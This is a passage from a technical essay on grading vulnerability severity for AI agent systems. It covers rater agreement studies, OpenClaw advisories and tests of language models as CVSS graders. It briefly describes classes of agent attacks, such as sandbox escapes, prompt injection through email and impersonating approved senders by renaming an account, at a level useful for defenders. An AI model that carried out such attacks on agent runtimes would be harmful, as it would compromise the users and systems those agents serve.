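Two earlier studies compared people's scores with NVD's. According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi had 384 people use CVSS version 2 in 2015, and 38% of the evaluations gave a different severity from NVD. Allodi and colleagues tested 73 people in 2020, but left out Scope because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it. Both studies treated NVD's scores as correct, but later evidence weakens that assumption.

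### When published scores differ

Many software vendors and research groups can issue CVEs and score the flaws themselves. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares issuers' CVSS 3.1 scores with NVD's for 44,180 flaws. For 194 of 266 issuers (73%), the issuer and NVD scored the typical flaw differently on at least one of the eight metrics. The share falls to 48% if we assume that NVD agrees with every issuer's score it left alone.

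Some differences are legitimate, for instance when a distributor ships the software with an extra protection enabled. Inconsistent grading by a single issuer is harder to excuse. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws for which an issuer had published identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. Microsoft had given different vectors within 75 of 159 such groups. Its descriptions often follow templates, so some of those flaws may have differed, but a customer reading the advisories could not have known how.

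Disagreement was also generally more likely when the issuer published first than when NVD did, possibly because issuers who could already see NVD's score tended to follow it. Ana and Ben must not see each other's grades, because copying would look like agreement.

Comparing two graders is informative only if both are answering the same question. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems and found kappas between -0.01 and 0.01. The other systems included the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and SSVC, which recommends an action. A flaw can be severe but unlikely to attract attackers, so this low agreement doesn't show that any of the systems is badly designed.

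The same applies to OWASP's risk rating, an older method than AIVSS. It averages one set of factors for likelihood and another for impact, and rates a risk critical only if both averages are high. An easily exploited leak of a valuable key could be critical under this method, but a pure loss of confidentiality can't score above 8.6 in CVSS 3.1, which is below critical. A sandbox escape that few attackers could carry out might be critical in CVSS but only medium in OWASP's rating. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review drawing on 198 works, assigned severity levels to threats to LLM systems. In such a review, the choice of method can determine how many threats are rated critical, even if every grader applies it perfectly.

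### An agreement test for agent threats

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents pay for things on a user's behalf. Eight people from universities and companies each used AIVSS to rate 15 of 25 threats to the protocol, answering the questions on CVSS and on the agent's traits. The researchers then calculated the severity bands, so arithmetic mistakes could not affect the result.

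| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters chose the same band | 92% | 85% to 98% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings. Gwet's AC2 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is less affected by how unevenly the ratings are spread. Both measures gave generous credit here when ratings were one band apart, which is partly why AC2 is so high. The wide interval for alpha shows how much a few threats can change the result in a sample of 25.

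These raters agreed far more than the CVSS users did, but their test was easier. They practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire specified the deployment for each threat, which removed a common cause of disagreement. The test compared only the final bands. Two people can answer several questions differently and still reach the same band, so a maintainer who wants to find unclear questions has to compare the answers too.

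### What the OpenClaw records show

OpenClaw has the largest public record of flaws in an agent runtime. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system affected. The gateway had the most, with 121, of which seven were critical and 47 high. The container boundary had 39, of which two were critical and 14 high. Similar shares were rated high or critical: 45% for the gateway and 41% for the container boundary.

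The count of only two critical flaws at the container boundary may reflect OpenClaw's grading as much as its containers. The severity levels behind that count probably come from the advisories themselves, and on GitHub a project's own maintainers normally set them. The proposed scheme starts most sandbox escapes at critical, and it rates the OpenShell write flaw critical where GitHub's database rated it moderate.

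The number of advisories also depends on how a project divides its flaws. Thirteen advisories record the same mistake in different messaging connections. OpenClaw recognized approved senders by a name that users could change, so a stranger could rename an account to match an approved one. The figures also depend on where researchers look. In February, command checks accounted for the largest share of advisories, at 24%. By April their share had fallen to 16%, although the number of these advisories had risen from 46 to 77.

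Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used 446 OpenClaw advisories that could be tied to source code. They define five boundaries, such as the one between a proposed operation and the program that carries it out. An analyst classifies a flaw by going through the boundaries in a fixed order and stopping at the first where the necessary check was missing. A severity table could use the same rule to decide which boundary a flaw belongs to, though two analysts would still have to agree on what was missing. The classification leaves out the integrity of audit logs, so it provides no evidence about how common fabricated receipts are.

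In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked beyond advisories to 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness and concluded that failures at trust boundaries kept recurring. Two people reviewed each item, and kappa ranged from 0.875 to 0.920 across the three datasets they checked. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers which reports to include and what was wrong in them, not how severe each problem was. Many of the reports also describe concerns that nobody has confirmed as exploitable.

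One project's advisories can't show whether its grades are consistent, because each flaw usually has only one grade from the project. The advisories also leave out rejected reports, and OpenClaw's trust model excludes many reports. To test the proposed scheme on these records, a maintainer could have two outsiders grade a sample that includes some rejected reports, without seeing the published levels.

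### Grading by language models

Language models could grade far more reports than people can and provide a second set of grades at low cost. In the two most recent studies, both from 2026, the models often chose the wrong severity level, but most of them were old.

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform. The vendor and the researcher had already agreed on a CVSS vector for each report. The newest model, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. The others, all released in 2023 or 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

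Without extra training, the models graded at most 49.6% of the reports correctly. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.2%. Most errors were overestimates, and every combination of model and prompt graded at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a sample report, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues suggest that a high grade needs only one plausible line of attack, while a low one needs evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports seldom provide.

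The way a researcher describes a flaw also affects its score. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and gave installing a login key as an example. The agreed vector recorded no loss of confidentiality, because overwriting a file reveals nothing. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the confidentiality loss High. People sometimes make the same choice, as GitHub did for Semantic Kernel's file-writing flaw. The models also tended to treat serious harm as a change of Scope, and to assume the worst when a report left something out.

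A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced some of these problems. Feng and colleagues gave it four reports, the CVSS specification and a calculation tool. It made no arithmetic errors, but the wording of the reports still affected its scores. One report described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 scored the original report 6.1 because it reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account. The score fell to 4.2 when a form separated what the researcher had demonstrated from what the researcher claimed, and to 2.4 when a version of the form stated that the researcher had not claimed a takeover. The published scores for the same flaw were even further apart, at 3.5 from NVD and 8.1 from Huntr.

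Four reports are too few to show how well current models grade, but the form is a sensible idea for human graders too. The triage test already covers where the attacker starts, where the effect occurs and which check failed. A report form could add a separate space for consequences the researcher has not demonstrated.

Missing context is another cause of error. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model explore the code around a flaw. The model judges how an attacker could reach the flawed function by tracing the functions that lead to it, and judges the harm by tracing the functions it calls. The model then writes a summary for each CVSS metric, and a smaller trained model chooses each metric's value. In one case, a function that decodes images seemed to read only local files, but the surrounding code showed that the program could also download images.

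The method chose the right severity for 47.2% of the flaws, compared with 41.3% for the best trained model that saw only the flawed function. Models that Jiang and colleagues only prompted got between 15% and 35% right. These were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from spring 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder from later that year, and the small Llama 3.1 from 2024. The extra context didn't help with every metric. Accuracy on Attack Vector fell from 73% to 68%, even though the image decoder example was meant to show why context matters for that metric.

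Both studies compared models' grades with a single published answer, so their figures mix the models' errors with disputes about the answer. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports that Opus 5.5 graded. A fairer test would have two people and a model grade the same reports, then compare the model's kappa with each person to the kappa between the two people. Similar figures would mean that the model agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other. The maintainer would have to repeat the test after changing models, since the average score in SkillVetBench varied more with the grading model than with the type of flaw.

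### Signs of a failing scheme

A rising share of critical grades could mean that grading has become looser or that researchers are finding worse flaws. To tell which, a maintainer can mix old reports into the current queue without their original grades. If the old reports mostly come back with higher grades, the standard has shifted. Ordinary inconsistency would raise grades about as often as it lowered them, as happened in the nine-month CVSS follow-up. Bounties can cause the standard to shift, because researchers have a reason to contest grades that are too low but not grades that are too high.

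Appeals are more useful if the maintainer records which boundary each one concerns. Repeated appeals about the same boundary suggest that the map is unclear or that the boundary is in the wrong place. OpenClaw's decision to treat memory files as trusted is likely to cause such appeals. If researchers usually win them, the rule needs to change, but if they usually lose, the rule may be sound but badly explained. The maintainer should also check some grades that nobody appealed, since researchers won't appeal a grade that is too high.

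Frequent regrading after attacks is a third sign. An attack alone should change only a flaw's priority. If the severity level also rises, either the graders are confusing severity with priority or the attack revealed harm that they missed. Recording the reason for each change shows which it was. If graders keep missing the same kind of harm, such as credentials that an escaped program could read, the severity table should mention it so that they look for it the first time.
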